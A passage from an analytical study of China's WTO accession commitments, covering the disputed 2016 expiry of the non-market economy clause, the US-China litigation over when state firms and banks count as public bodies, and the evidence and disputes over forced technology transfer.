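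Since 1955 GATT has let importers set aside home prices in a country where the state has a complete or nearly complete monopoly of trade and fixes all prices. China had moved well beyond that by 2001, so some members insisted on a rule written for China. Under subparagraph (a) of Section 15, in the WTO's text, an importing country must use either Chinese prices or a method "not based on a strict comparison" with them. Two rules govern the choice:

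- Under (a)(i), it must use Chinese prices if the producers can "clearly show" that market economy conditions prevail in their industry.
- Under (a)(ii), it may use the other method if they cannot.

The Protocol does not define market economy conditions. Few producers met the test. The European Commission granted 41 of the 248 requests it received between 2006 and 2015.

Subparagraph (d) gave China three ways out. China could persuade another member, under that member's own law, that it was a market economy or that one of its industries operated under market conditions, and (a)(ii) would expire "in any event" 15 years after accession. China's attempts at persuasion mostly failed. The European Commission found in 2008 that China met one of its five criteria, and the US Commerce Department refused to recognise it as a market economy in 2006 and again in 2017. The European Union had recognised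 Russia as a market economy in 2002, which Du takes as a sign that such decisions are political as well as legal.

### Four readings of one expiry date

Only (a)(ii) expired. The opening words of subparagraph (a) remain, and so does (a)(i).

China's reading, which Du supports, is that the opening words allow two methods and (a)(ii) was the only permission to use the second, so only Chinese prices are left. On this reading, "in any event" means that the permission lapsed whether or not China had become a market economy. Du agrees with Miranda (2014), who otherwise opposes the Chinese reading in *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, that this would not oblige anyone to call China a market economy. The weak point is that (a)(i) would no longer have any effect. If the negotiators wanted the whole arrangement to end, they could have written that all of subparagraph (a)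 would expire.

The European Union based its defence on that oddity. It argued that the surviving parts must still allow outside prices in some circumstances, and that the expiry only shifted the burden of proof from Chinese exporters, who had had to show that market conditions existed, to investigators, who would now have to show that they did not. The EU also relied on paragraph 150 of the Working Party's report, which mentions China's continuing transition and the difficulty of comparing prices. Du replies that paragraph 150 is not one of the binding paragraphs.

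The United States went further in USTR's *European Union*, a legal paper from November 2017. It argued that Section 15 had only confirmed an existing right to reject non-market prices, and that this right outlived (a)(ii). GATT defines dumping as selling below "the comparable price, in the ordinary course of trade", and in the American view only a price set by a market is comparable. The United States also pointed to Poland, Romania and Hungary, which joined GATT between 1967 and 1973 with planned economies, and whose trading partners had kept the right to replace their prices.

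This is hard to reconcile with the effort that went into Section 15. In *The New WTO Law of Market Economy Status for China* (2018), the law professor Steve Charnovitz accuses Washington of reversing itself. He says USTR first treated Section 15 as a 15-year licence to use outside prices on Chinese goods, then claimed after the licence ran out that the clause had never added anything.

In Charnovitz's reading, (a)(i) survives as a right. Under it, every member must use Chinese prices for any Chinese industry that can clearly show market conditions, and a WTO panel makes the final decision on whether the industry has shown them. Members may still use outside prices for other industries. This reading gives every surviving word an effect, but a panel would have to define "market economy", a term that WTO anti-dumping law does not contain.

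### The case that ended without a ruling

China asked the European Union for consultations on 12 December 2016, the day after the expiry, in the case known as DS516. A parallel complaint against the United States never reached a panel. Nineteen governments joined DS516 as third parties, and Robert Lighthizer, then US Trade Representative, warned that a bad decision would be "cataclysmic for the WTO".

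At the hearing in December 2017, China relied partly on the clause's negotiating history. Its ambassador, Zhang Xiangchen, had taken part in almost every round of the talks with the United States. *Chinese Ambassador's statement at the Oral Hearing in EU* (2017) quotes him as saying that the American claim of a longstanding right left him "dumbfounded", because Section 15 had been one of the toughest issues between the two sides. By his account, which Du retells, the United States demanded special rules and China accepted them only if they had a definite end. The Americans proposed a review after the transition to decide whether the method should continue. China refused, and after several rounds the two sides settled on 15 years.

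That is one party's memory, given in litigation, but a statement from the other side supports it. Karel De Gucht, then the European trade commissioner, said in November 2013 that China would get market economy status in 2016. In 2011 the Appellate Body had remarked, in a case about European duties on Chinese steel fasteners, that the special rules would expire in 2016. *The U.S. View of Section 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* (2017) quotes the United States' answer that nobody had asked the judges to interpret the clause in that case. Du concedes this but thinks the remark is too clear to ignore.

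*Multiple Permissible Interpretations in the DS516 Case* (2017) quotes the European Union's submission that, under the Anti-Dumping Agreement, a panel must uphold a duty that rests on a "permissible" interpretation of the rules. If a panel accepted that standard, the government charging the duty would win wherever the text could fairly bear two meanings. The EU added that all the members had endorsed its interpretation when they approved China's terms.

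The panel was due to finish by mid-2019, but that June it suspended its work at China's request, and its authority lapsed a year later. China gave no formal reason. Gao records two suspicions. One is that a confidential draft of the ruling had gone against China, as Bloomberg reported. The other is that the suspension was connected with the US pausing a separate case against China over intellectual property. The draft has never been published. If China did lose, the panel may have accepted the American argument about the general rules and said little about Section 15, so we cannot infer what the clause means from the reported defeat.

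In December 2017, without waiting for the judges, the EU dropped the category of non-market economy and allowed itself to disregard prices in any country with "significant distortions". Its first report under the new law was on China. China's commerce ministry answered that WTO rules contain no concept of significant distortions, according to *China says EU anti-dumping methodology violates WTO rules*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Du thinks the new law probably breaches the Anti-Dumping Agreement, because it replaces costs that producers actually paid. Despite its objection, China has since begun to find non-market conditions in some industries in rich countries and to disregard their prices.

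### Two looser promises

Section 15 at least contained a date and a procedure, while China's promise that its state-owned and state-invested enterprises would act only on commercial considerations had neither. It just listed price, quantity, marketability and availability as examples of those considerations.

Qin points out that the Protocol never defines these enterprises, and the examples of commercial considerations do not clarify much either. Suppose a state power company buys Chinese turbines for 5 percent more than a foreign firm bid. It may have wanted quick repairs from a nearby factory, which is a commercial reason, or a ministry may have asked it to support local industry. The contract would look the same in either case. An outsider might detect a pattern over hundreds of such purchases, but would still have to rule out commercial reasons for it.

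American lawyers did find some evidence from sources outside Beijing's control. In USTR's *U.S. Third Party Oral Statement*, delivered to the DS516 panel in 2018, they said that the Chinese government and the Communist Party directly and indirectly controlled the allocation of resources. USTR's *U.S. Responses to the EU's Questions Following the Second Panel Meeting* (2018) cites a filing by Sinopec, a state oil company, with the American securities regulator. Sinopec had no wish to help Washington, and American law punishes false statements in such filings. But evidence of general influence over a company does not show that an official decided a particular purchase. It also leaves open whether the company's own acts count as the state's, a question WTO judges have had to answer in subsidy cases.

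The other loose promise concerned the Government Procurement Agreement, an optional WTO treaty whose parties open government purchasing to one another's suppliers. China said it intended to join and would start negotiations "as soon as possible". Qin counts 14 such undertakings among the 15 other governments that had joined the WTO since 1995. China made its first offer at the end of 2007, six years after it entered the WTO, and had still not joined the agreement after twenty years.

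No other member could have pointed to a particular day in those twenty years when China broke its word. The existing parties must also accept China's offer before it can join, so China could blame them for part of the delay. The 90-day translation rule did have a deadline, but China was almost certain to miss it. A deadline for China's first offer would have been better than either commitment, because China controlled when it made one.

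China also obtained a binding paragraph under which purchases by state enterprises would not count as government procurement. Foreign suppliers seeking those sales therefore had to rely on China's promise that the enterprises would buy on commercial considerations, and on the ordinary rules against discrimination.

### Why negotiators accept vague words

Section 15 suggests that vague wording is easy to accept when both sides expect events to make it irrelevant. Du thinks the Europeans accepted a deadline because they were optimistic about China's market reforms. If China had become a market economy by 2016, every reading of the clause would have led to the same duty, so the parties could leave their disagreement in the text without expecting to have to resolve it.

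Some of the obscurity may also be due to bad drafting. The sentence that sets the deadline refers to (a)(ii), the sentence before it refers to "the provisions of subparagraph (a)", and the one after it refers to "the non-market economy provisions of subparagraph (a)". The negotiators had just spent several rounds on whether there would be a deadline, and may not have noticed that they were using three expressions. American lawyers later treated the differences as deliberate.

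Domestic politics probably mattered as well. President Clinton could show Congress a sentence about state firms acting commercially, and China's leaders could sign it without selling any companies. A precise version, such as a ban on Party officials choosing the heads of state firms, would have forced both sides to find out how much they disagreed and might have prevented an agreement.

Other commitments cannot be worded precisely. Nobody can list in advance every good commercial reason for a purchase, or every AI incident "serious" enough to report. Governments then choose a general standard and leave the details to a court. That was reasonable in 2001, when the WTO had a working court. It works less well if the complainant can stop a case before the ruling, as China did, or if the loser can appeal to a court that cannot hear cases.

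Charnovitz wanted the panel to apply the old rule of interpreting unclear words against the side that drafted them. Doing so would give drafters a reason to be clear, but it requires knowing who the drafter was. Tu (2026), in *China, the WTO, and the limits of autonomous opening up*, says that the WTO largely drafted the Protocol and that China could adjust only details such as tariff rates. Zhang describes much harder bargaining over Section 15, in which China refused an American proposal and obtained a deadline.

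### The letter and the spirit

Gao describes the accusation that China has violated both the letter and the spirit of WTO rules. A milder version is that China kept the letter but broke the spirit. The Chinese reply is that China never promised to become a market economy. In *Why China Hasn't Broken WTO Rules* (Caixin Global, 2018), the economist Yu Yongding argued that Washington had admitted as much when it called its support for China's entry a mistake. He thought the Americans were dissatisfied with the promises themselves, like "a losing team trying to change the rules mid-game". He reads too much into the admission, because China could have broken its promises even if they were too weak.

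Several facts support the reply. WTO agreements do not prescribe an economic system. Paragraph 150 is the part of the accession text that comes closest to describing China's goal as a full market economy, and it is not binding. Section 15 allowed for the possibility that China would not be a market economy by 2016, since its deadline applied regardless. China's partners also knew what it was aiming for. The Communist Party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal in 1992, and China wrote the phrase into its constitution in 1993. An American trade official, Douglas Newkirk, remarked that GATT "was not written with a Socialist Market Economy in mind".

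But the reply fails on the price promise. Section 9 of the Protocol requires China to let market forces set prices, except for a short list of goods and services that includes tobacco, salt, medicines, grain and the post. Qin calls this an "overall market economy obligation" and the most significant promise China made. Together with the promise about state firms, it covers a good part of what people mean by a market economy. Yu's list of China's major commitments includes neither promise. Tu, who heads an institute for WTO studies in Beijing, says accession was the only time in more than forty years of reform that China built a market economy system comprehensively and from the top down.

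Section 9 has limits too. A government can let the price of steel float while it steers cheap credit and land to the mills, and China's statement about how its state banks lend is not binding. Critics of China's industrial plans and state lending therefore often appeal to the spirit of the deal, except where the subsidy rules apply. Critics who say that officials tell state firms what to buy can appeal to the letter, but their claim is hard to prove, which may be why they so often talk about the spirit instead.

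The two sides partly swap arguments over Section 15. The United States focuses on which subparagraph expired and which did not, while China appeals to what all the negotiators had understood.

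## State banks, state firms and the question of whose act it is

Cheap credit from a state bank breaks no clear promise in China's accession terms, so a government that objects to it has to use the WTO's subsidy rules. Those rules restrain governments, but much of the support that foreign competitors complain about reaches Chinese firms through banks and companies. The United States and China litigated for more than ten years over when a state-owned company acts for the state.

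### What counts as a subsidy

Under Article 1 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy normally exists when "a government or any public body" makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit. The contribution can be money (a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares), a tax that the government does not collect, or goods and services other than general infrastructure. A private company's contribution also counts if a government "entrusts or directs" the company to make it.

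Suppose a bank in China lends a tyre maker 1 billion yuan at 3 percent a year, when a commercial lender would have charged 7 percent. The contribution is the whole loan. The benefit is the interest the tyre maker saves, which is 4 percent of 1 billion, or 40 million yuan a year. If it sells 2 billion yuan of tyres a year, the subsidy is worth 2 percent of its sales. An importing country whose own tyre makers had suffered harm could then charge a duty of about 2 percent.

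The 7 percent is hard to establish because, if the state owns nearly all the banks, the going rate in China may itself reflect state influence. In a real case about tyres, the US Commerce Department rejected Chinese interest rates for this reason and calculated a substitute.

The lender's status is even harder to settle. A loan from the city's finance bureau is clearly a government act. If a private bank made the same loan on its own initiative, it would be a poor decision but not a subsidy. A loan from a state-owned commercial bank could count as either a government act or a private one.

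### Majority ownership or governmental authority

The tyre case was one of four American investigations that China challenged together in the WTO dispute DS379. The others concerned woven sacks and two kinds of steel pipe. The Commerce Department had found that state companies sold the exporters cheap steel, rubber and petrochemicals, and that state banks lent cheaply to the tyre makers. It asked China only about the suppliers' ownership, and treated them as public bodies because the Chinese government owned most of their shares. In some earlier cases it had also looked at whether officials sat on a company's board, whether the government controlled its activities, whether it pursued government policies and whether a statute had created it.

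China argued that a public body must resemble a government agency, with power from the state to perform governmental functions, and that a steel company selling coil to a pipe maker has no such power. The United States replied that a government with a controlling interest in a company decides what that company does, and that a narrower test would let states hand out subsidies through their companies. It added that the words "any public body" would be redundant if they meant the same thing as a government agency. The first-instance panel sided with the United States.

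The Appellate Body reversed the panel in March 2011. The WTO's *United States* (2011) concludes that a company is a public body only if it has or exercises "governmental authority". The agreement groups governments and public bodies under the single word "government", so the judges reasoned that the two must share something essential, which they took to be authority over people's conduct. A public body can also "entrust or direct" a private one, and the judges thought it needed authority of its own to do so. State ownership is evidence of governmental authority but is not enough to establish it. Evidence that a government has and uses meaningful control over a company can support the inference that the company has this authority.

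The step about directing private companies is open to doubt, because a parent company directs its subsidiaries every day without any governmental authority.

The American lawyers had warned that officials could hide behind their shareholding and give instructions in private. The judges answered that nobody may interpret a treaty on the assumption that a party means to evade it, and that the clause on entrusting and directing already covers secret instructions. This reasoning is neat as law but does not help an investigator much, because the judges required positive evidence of the instruction, and the American complaint was that such evidence stays hidden.

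The Commerce Department lost on the steel, rubber and petrochemical suppliers because it had little evidence except ownership, but it won on the banks. Article 34 of China's commercial banking law requires banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". In its share offering, the Bank of China had told investors that the law required banks to take government policy into account in lending. In 2005 the OECD reported that the government appointed the state banks' chief executives and that the Party kept significant influence over the choice. The judges said they were not sure they would have reached the department's conclusion, but they found that the evidence supported it.

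All this evidence was public, and some of it came from the Chinese side. It is hard to reconcile with the Chinese representative's statement during the accession talks that state banks lent to state firms "exclusively under market conditions".

### The charge that the judges wrote new law

WTO judges may not add to members' obligations or take away their rights. American officials accuse the Appellate Body of doing both, and the public body ruling is one of their main examples. *The way the AB has approached WTO case law is not helping* (2019), a post on the trade law blog Regulating for Globalization, makes the charge bluntly. It argues that the test requires governmental authority, which regulators need but a state power company or steel mill lacks by nature, because it sells things and regulates nobody. On this view, the test in effect deletes public bodies from the agreement.

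Article 1 contains neither the phrase "governmental authority" nor the American phrase about control. The agreement leaves "public body" undefined, so any court deciding a case had to add something. The claim that public bodies have vanished goes too far, since the banks were commercial lenders and still met the test. The critics are more convincing about steel mills, because few countries have a law that tells mills whom to supply in the way China's banking law tells banks how to lend.

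Governments had noticed the problem when China joined the WTO. According to the Working Party's report, some members wanted to make clear that Chinese state firms and banks acted as part of the government when they made financial contributions. The Chinese representative replied that such contributions would not necessarily confer a benefit, which left open whether the firms and banks were acting as part of the government. China did accept special terms on subsidies to its state-owned enterprises, but those terms do not cover financial contributions that the enterprises make to others.

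China also has a good argument. Many governments own companies, and a majority-ownership test would make every sale by a state-owned European power company a possible subsidy. The best American reply is that a state firm charging market prices confers no benefit, so its sales are not subsidies under either side's test.

### The second case

China brought a second complaint, DS437, in May 2012. According to the WTO's *United States* (2017), it covered 17 American investigations begun between 2007 and 2012, on goods from solar panels to kitchen shelving. In 2014 a panel found that the Commerce Department had again relied on ownership or control alone in 12 of them. The United States did not appeal on that point, and the department redid its findings.

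The US Department of Commerce sent the Chinese government a questionnaire about each supplier and added two long memoranda on how the Chinese state works. The WTO's *United States* (2019) sets out the memoranda's argument. China's constitution requires the state to uphold the socialist market economy, in which the state sector leads. The department called this a governmental function and argued that the state uses its companies to perform it. As evidence it cited the state's control over top appointments, the agency that supervises state companies, industrial policies that push firms towards certain behaviour, and Communist Party committees inside enterprises.

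The department concluded that every Chinese company in which the state has a controlling stake is a public body. Companies with a smaller state stake, or none, could also qualify, case by case. The department had lost the first dispute because it relied on majority ownership. Its new rule produced almost the same results but was backed by far more evidence.

China answered the questionnaire in five of the 12 investigations. It said that its industrial plans provided a framework but did not take effect on their own, that neither the government nor the Party set targets for output or prices, and that the Party had no role in choosing senior managers. In the other seven, China did not answer, and the department filled the gaps with assumptions unfavorable to it. The department found the suppliers to be public bodies in all 12, so Beijing may have had reason to doubt that answering was worthwhile.

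At the WTO, China argued that the department had to show a "clear logical connection" between the governmental function and the particular sale of steel. It also accused the United States of changing its position, because American lawyers in an earlier case about Indian steel had tied governmental functions to the contributions that Article 1 lists. The United States denied this and argued that the seller must be governmental but the particular sale need not be. Australia agreed, saying investigators could not be expected to prove a link for every transaction. Japan proposed asking whether a company's structure allows it to act on more than commercial considerations.

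The second panel rejected China's argument in 2018, and the Appellate Body left that result in place in July 2019. But the Appellate Body also refused to adopt the American definition, under which a public body would be any entity that a government meaningfully controls, so that its resources are the public's. One of the three judges wrote separately that the 2011 definition had been the "original mistake" and that a government's ability to control a company should be enough to make it a public body.

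China was right that the function the department chose is too broad. A state mill might uphold the socialist market economy by selling steel at low prices, selling it at high prices or closing, so the function cannot be used to tell a state act from a commercial one. But China's own test would have protected nearly every state company, since hardly any government regards selling steel as one of its functions.

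### Winning on the seller and losing on the price

The United States still lost the case, mostly over how it measured the subsidies. To show that state mills had sold steel cheaply, the department compared their prices with prices outside China. It argued that state intervention had distorted the whole Chinese steel market, including private mills' prices. Most of the judges accepted that investigators may use foreign prices when domestic ones are distorted, but found that the department had not explained how the intervention had changed the prices of these particular products.

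The dissenting judge thought this unreasonable. The department's analysis and evidence ran to hundreds of pages, and the majority was in effect asking the department to measure the distortion by studying prices it had already found to be distorted.

The judges also faulted the department's finding that the subsidies were specific. Investigators must consider how long a "subsidy programme" has been in operation, and the department had not adequately shown that one existed. Cases against informal support, such as the sale of steel below its value, will often fail on this point because no ministry announces such support as a programme.

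The department kept its duties in place after redoing its findings, so China asked for the right to retaliate. On 26 January 2022 a WTO arbitrator capped retaliation at $645.121 million a year (Raja 2022, *China can seek $645 million in retaliation in US CVD dispute*). China had asked for $2.4 billion a year, and the United States had argued for no more than $120 million, according to WITA, a trade association in Washington.

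China Daily's *WTO allows China to impose retaliatory tariffs on US imports* (2022) presented the award as permission to retaliate. But the arbitrator wrote that China "may request authorisation" up to the amount of the award, as quoted in the newspaper Business Recorder. China therefore still had to ask the other WTO members, though they can refuse such a request only by consensus.

In *China criticizes US for failing to implement WTO rulings*, Kanth (2022) quotes China's statement that the award proved the United States had "abused trade remedy measures". USTR (2022) called the decision "deeply disappointing" and blamed "erroneous Appellate Body interpretations". By then the United States had won most of the argument about who counts as the state, so its objection applies better to the rulings on prices. China's reading is closer to the record on one point, since the United States had still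 not brought its duties into line with the rulings nearly ten years after the complaint.

According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the 2011 ruling was one source of the American dissatisfaction that led Washington to block appointments to the Appellate Body until it could no longer hear appeals.

### Support that comes without an order

Both disputes concerned companies that sold goods or lent money and had known shareholders. Investigators still needed years to settle whether the companies' acts were the state's, and several common forms of state support are harder to trace.

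**Cheap inputs.** Chatham House reports that China's competitors worry that state firms get soft loans and special access to energy and land, then pass the advantage on to their customers. Suppose a state mill sells a pipe maker 100,000 tonnes of steel at 3,600 yuan a tonne instead of 4,000. The pipe maker gains 40 million yuan, as much as the tyre maker gained from its cheap loan. If state mills supply most of the market, private mills have to match their price, and the 4,000-yuan price can be found only abroad. An investigator then has to prove that the mill is a public body and defend using a foreign price as the benchmark. The mill may also have had an ordinary reason for the discount, such as the size of the order.

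A five-year plan may name an industry as a priority without ordering any company to do anything. The Appellate Body interprets "direct" as involving some degree of compulsion, and "entrust" as giving someone a responsibility. A private bank that lends cheaply to a favoured industry because it expects the city to rescue the borrower has been neither directed nor entrusted, even though the plan may have changed the interest rate. The state banks were an easier case because a law required them to follow industrial policy.

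The Commerce Department treats the Party and the state together as China's government when it sets these duties. This is reasonable, since the Party makes policy and the state carries it out. But the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, so private companies have branches too, and a branch is weak evidence of who decided a given price. Meeting minutes would help, but outsiders rarely see them. Any judgement about the state ties of AI companies faces the same difficulty.

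Government guidance funds combine all these difficulties. A ministry or a city puts public money into an investment fund, invites state firms, banks and private investors to add more, and has managers buy shares in companies in industries the state wants to develop. The finance ministry and the state tobacco company both invested in the national chip fund that Beijing set up in 2014.

Suppose a city fund buys a tenth of a chipmaker for 1 billion yuan. Buying shares counts as a financial contribution, but this purchase may be hard to attribute to the city. The buyer is a partnership, the city may have supplied only 30 percent of its money, and its managers may be private, with a contract that names an industry but no company. Under the subsidies agreement, a state purchase of shares confers a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors, who often pay high prices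 for young, unprofitable technology firms. Private money in the fund makes the terms look commercial, even if the city has quietly agreed to bear the first losses. Outsiders might wait ten years to learn whether the fund overpaid, and even then a loss could be the result of bad luck.

An investigator can compare the interest rate on a bank loan with another rate, but a share in a young company has no similar benchmark. Money therefore becomes harder to challenge when it moves from loans into funds that buy such shares, whether or not that was the reason for the move.

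One solution would be to write better rules. In *China and the WTO*, Mavroidis and Sapir (2021) point out that many early members of GATT also had state firms, but these caused little trouble because the members shared an unwritten understanding that markets would decide most things. Mavroidis and Sapir want to turn part of that understanding into treaty language, so that China could keep its state firms but would have to change how they behave. China would have to agree to such a text, and in its 2019 proposals for WTO reform it asked other members to recognise state-owned enterprises as "equal players" alongside private ones.

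## Technology transfer demanded without a written rule

When a foreign carmaker gives its designs to a joint venture in China, the Chinese partner, often a state firm, may have bargained for them, or an official may have demanded them. In Section 7.3 of its 2001 Accession Protocol, China promised that no national or local authority would make approval of an investment depend on "performance requirements of any kind", including the transfer of technology. It also promised not to enforce contract terms that impose such requirements.

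China made two other promises on this point. In paragraph 49 of the Working Party's report, which is binding, it confirmed that the terms of a technology transfer need only the agreement of the companies involved. Section 2 of the Protocol lets China enforce only trade rules it has published, so an official who enforces an unpublished demand for technology probably breaks that promise too. Both promises are clear by the standards of the accession documents, but to apply them, an outsider has to know what an official said to a company.

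### How the pressure was said to work

In 2017, a foreign company that wanted to build electric cars in China needed a Chinese partner, because foreigners could own at most half of a car plant. This cap forced the company to negotiate with a partner that wanted its technology. The cap did not itself break a WTO rule, because the WTO has no general rules on who may own a factory.

The company then needed the authorities' approval. *China* (2019), the European Union's formal WTO complaint, sets out the rules. The technology a foreign partner brought to a joint venture had to be advanced and suited to China's needs, and the partner owed compensation for losses if it deliberately supplied outdated technology. The application had to describe the technology for officials to examine, and they could refuse any venture that did not fit the development of the national economy. Another rule required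 makers of electric vehicles to "understand and master" the relevant technology and to keep design software, manuals and technical drawings in China. A new joint venture could often meet that requirement only with technology from its foreign parent.

These rules gave officials several chances to hint that approval would come sooner if the company licensed its battery design to its partner, though none of the rules required a license. Officials could then grant approval without attaching a condition, and the only record would be a contract that both companies had signed.

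Other governments raised the matter long before 2017. In the investment measures committee's 2006 review of China, the United States asked about technology conditions in the car and steel policies. According to the WTO minutes, a Chinese official answered that car projects had to document the source of their technology only so that the authorities could verify it, and that Chinese and foreign firms faced the same requirement. He said the steel policy's demand that investors own their technology was a qualification for investing, not a compulsory transfer. Proving that one has a technology is indeed different from handing it over, but equal treatment is a weaker defence, because Section 7.3 bans the condition whether or not Chinese firms also face it.

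### Seventy submissions and few names

The United States gathered its evidence in an investigation it opened in August 2017 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the government penalise foreign practices it finds unreasonable, even if they break no treaty. USTR both ran the investigation and judged the findings. It held a public hearing in October 2017 and invited two rounds of written comments. According to a White House memorandum of March 2018, it received about 70 submissions from academics, think tanks, law firms, trade associations and companies.

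USTR published four findings that month. The one most relevant to Section 7.3 was that China used ownership limits and administrative reviews to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology. The others concerned unfair licensing rules, state-backed purchases of American technology firms, and hacking to steal trade secrets.

Much of the evidence on pressure came from business groups. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents American companies that trade with China, told USTR that technology demands were "an acute concern of American companies in key sectors". In its 2017 member survey, 19 percent of respondents said they had been asked to transfer technology. Of these, a third said the request came from a central government body and a quarter from a local one, which is only about 6 percent and 5 percent of all respondents. Chinese companies presumably made many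 of the other requests, and Section 7.3 does not forbid requests from companies.

Another commonly cited figure is weaker evidence of official pressure. In a 2017 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 43 percent of respondents said that less need to transfer technology would have at least a somewhat significant effect on how much they invested, according to the National Law Review. A company could say this even if no official had pressed it to transfer technology.

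In the European Union Chamber of Commerce's 2019 survey, 20 percent of members said they had felt compelled to transfer technology in return for market access, up from 10 percent two years earlier. The pressure may have become more common, or European firms may have become more willing to report it after Washington made it a public issue.

Few companies would describe their own case in public. A company that names an official may need its next permit from that official's office, and its Chinese partner owns part of its factory. The company may also not want shareholders to learn that it gave away valuable technology. American officials told the WTO in 2011 that Chinese regulators were threatening to withhold approvals from firms that spoke out.

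A trade association can pass on its members' complaints without naming them, but it then has to leave out the date, the office and the words used, which anyone checking the complaint would need. China cannot question an unnamed official about an unnamed deal, so its commerce ministry had some reason to call the investigation "not objective". It is also unclear whether the complaints overstate or understate the problem. Some victims are afraid to speak, and surveys miss firms that refused the terms and left China. On the other hand, an anonymous company can exaggerate without consequences, and some had a motive to do so because they wanted Washington's help.

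When USTR did name companies, it relied at least partly on the press. Its November 2018 update drew on an article about several American firms, including the chipmaker Micron. According to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the article described Chinese officials who pressed American partners in joint ventures to give up technology, sent in antitrust investigators, and put experts who might pass secrets to local competitors on regulatory panels.

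### The reply that companies signed freely

The Chinese government argued in a September 2018 white paper that foreign companies had shared technology under voluntary contracts, for profit, and that no Chinese policy forced them to. USCBC's own submission partly supports this. USCBC wrote that its members "must make difficult choices" about sharing technology in return for access to the Chinese market, which could also describe an ordinary bargain. Many companies made a great deal of money in China on those terms.

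China breaches Section 7.3 if an official makes approval depend on the transfer, whether or not the company agreed freely. A demand from the partner alone is not a breach. If the partner is state-owned, one also has to decide whether it was acting for the state, a question the United States and China had spent years disputing over banks and steel mills.

The argument about contracts had also come up in the WTO committee, where China said in 2005 that no court or agency could alter an existing contract without the parties' consent. A year later the European delegate asked how, in that case, China meant to keep its promise not to enforce contract terms that imposed performance requirements.

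The claim that no rule required a transfer is harder to defend. The European complaint quotes a law that required a foreign partner's technology to be advanced, and regulations that made the technology subject to official approval. China could answer that a rule about the quality of technology does not require anyone to transfer it. But a foreign company that wanted to build cars in China needed a joint venture, and the authorities decided which ones to approve.

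### What reached the tribunals

The United States filed its own WTO complaint, DS542, in March 2018. It challenged only China's published licensing rules, including one that let a Chinese joint venture keep using a foreign partner's technology after the licence ended. The complaint did not cover the finding about pressure from officials.

Craig Allen, the president of USCBC, gave one reason in the South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more than a trade imbalance*, saying that WTO rules were "not clear enough on these issues". That is true of the general agreements, but Section 7.3 is clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* says the American position appeared to be that the dispute did not need to go to the WTO, and adds that USTR's report did not discuss the matter. The United States could impose tariffs based on its own findings,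 whereas a WTO panel would have required proof that China could contest.

On 3 June 2019 the United States asked the DS542 panel to suspend its work until the end of the year, according to the WTO's *China* (2019), and China agreed the next day. Further suspensions followed, and the panel's authority lapsed in 2021 without a ruling.

The European Union sued in June 2018, at first mainly over the licensing rules, as Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported. In December it widened the complaint, DS549, to cover joint ventures and investment approvals. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said that China's requirements "force or induce" European companies to transfer technology. In the revised complaint, the EU listed 34 laws, plans and other documents and included a single line about "unpublished measures". It relied on quoted articles of law, so no company had to testify that an official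 had threatened it. The case went no further than consultations.

WTO members can challenge an unwritten rule, but the standard of proof is high. In a 2006 EU case against American anti-dumping duties, the Appellate Body required the complainant to show exactly what the rule was, that it came from the state, and that it applied generally and would continue to apply. An official's hint at one meeting that a company should hand over technology would not be enough. The complaining government would need many companies to describe the same hint, and China, as the defendant, would have to see their evidence. A panel can limit who reads confidential papers, but it cannot hide from China which companies gave evidence.

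The EU did prove an unwritten Chinese policy in a later case, DS611, where the evidence was on paper. Chinese courts had ordered foreign patent owners not to pursue lawsuits in other countries. The panel traced the policy from guidelines of the Supreme People's Court through several judgments, according to EU Reporter's *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions*. The panel still rejected the EU's main legal argument, but the EU appealed to arbitrators, who in 2025 asked China to bring its measures into line with WTO rules, as Third World Network reported. Court orders leave a written record, which a licensing official can avoid by simply delaying a file.

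In the other ruling, issued in September 2020, a panel found that the Section 301 tariffs, which China had challenged in DS543, broke WTO rules. The United States had defended the tariffs as necessary to protect public morals, the same exception China had once claimed for its limits on imported books and films. The panel did not need to decide whether Chinese officials had pressed companies for technology. USTR said the ruling showed that the WTO needed reform, while a statement published by China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, welcomed the panel's "objective findings". The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases.

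### New laws and what outsiders can see

China changed its written rules quickly. In March 2019 its cabinet deleted the main licensing provisions that the United States and the EU had challenged, and about three months later the United States asked to suspend its WTO case, DS542. The legislature also passed a Foreign Investment Law that March, which replaced the old joint-venture law in January 2020. Article 22 forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means. An April 2019 amendment to the licensing law forbids them to make permits conditional on technology transfer, and China repeated the promise in its 2020 trade deal with Washington. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since the United States was also imposing tariffs and negotiating that deal.

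The new laws make it easier for a company to complain inside China, but the company still has to accuse an office whose approval it needs. Officials who made unwritten demands were not relying on the rules that China deleted.

The evidence on practice since then is thin. In the European chamber's 2020 survey, the share of members who felt compelled to transfer technology fell to 16 percent. USTR kept its tariffs after a 2024 review and raised some, though it also wanted to protect strategic industries at home. USTR's 2025 trade report, reprinted in the National Law Review, repeats complaints that officials pressed foreign firms to license technology on poor terms as a condition of helping to set China's technical standards. The report gives no dates beyond "over the years".

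The removal of the ownership caps is easier to check, because anyone can look up who owns a factory. China lifted the cap for electric cars in 2018 and for all passenger cars in 2022, and the American electric carmaker Tesla built a plant in Shanghai that it owns outright. A company without a Chinese partner doesn't face a partner's demands, and nobody has to find out what officials told it about taking a partner. The company still needs permits, however. Chinese carmakers were also already strong in electric vehicles when China opened the industry, so they had less need of foreign designs, and complaints might have fallen even if officials had not changed their behavior.

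## Rare earths and bank cards: what rulings changed

A tax on exports has to appear in a schedule that every exporter can read, but an official can hint that a company should share its designs without leaving a record. Governments that sued China over published measures such as export taxes usually won, and China usually changed the measures. The winning governments gained much more from the changes on minerals than from those on bank cards.

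### A list of 84 products

WTO members are generally free to tax their own exports, but China gave up most of that freedom in 2001. Section 11.3 of its Accession Protocol bans export duties except on 84 listed products, and an annex caps the rates on those. GATT separately restricts every member's use of export quotas, which limit the quantity a country exports.

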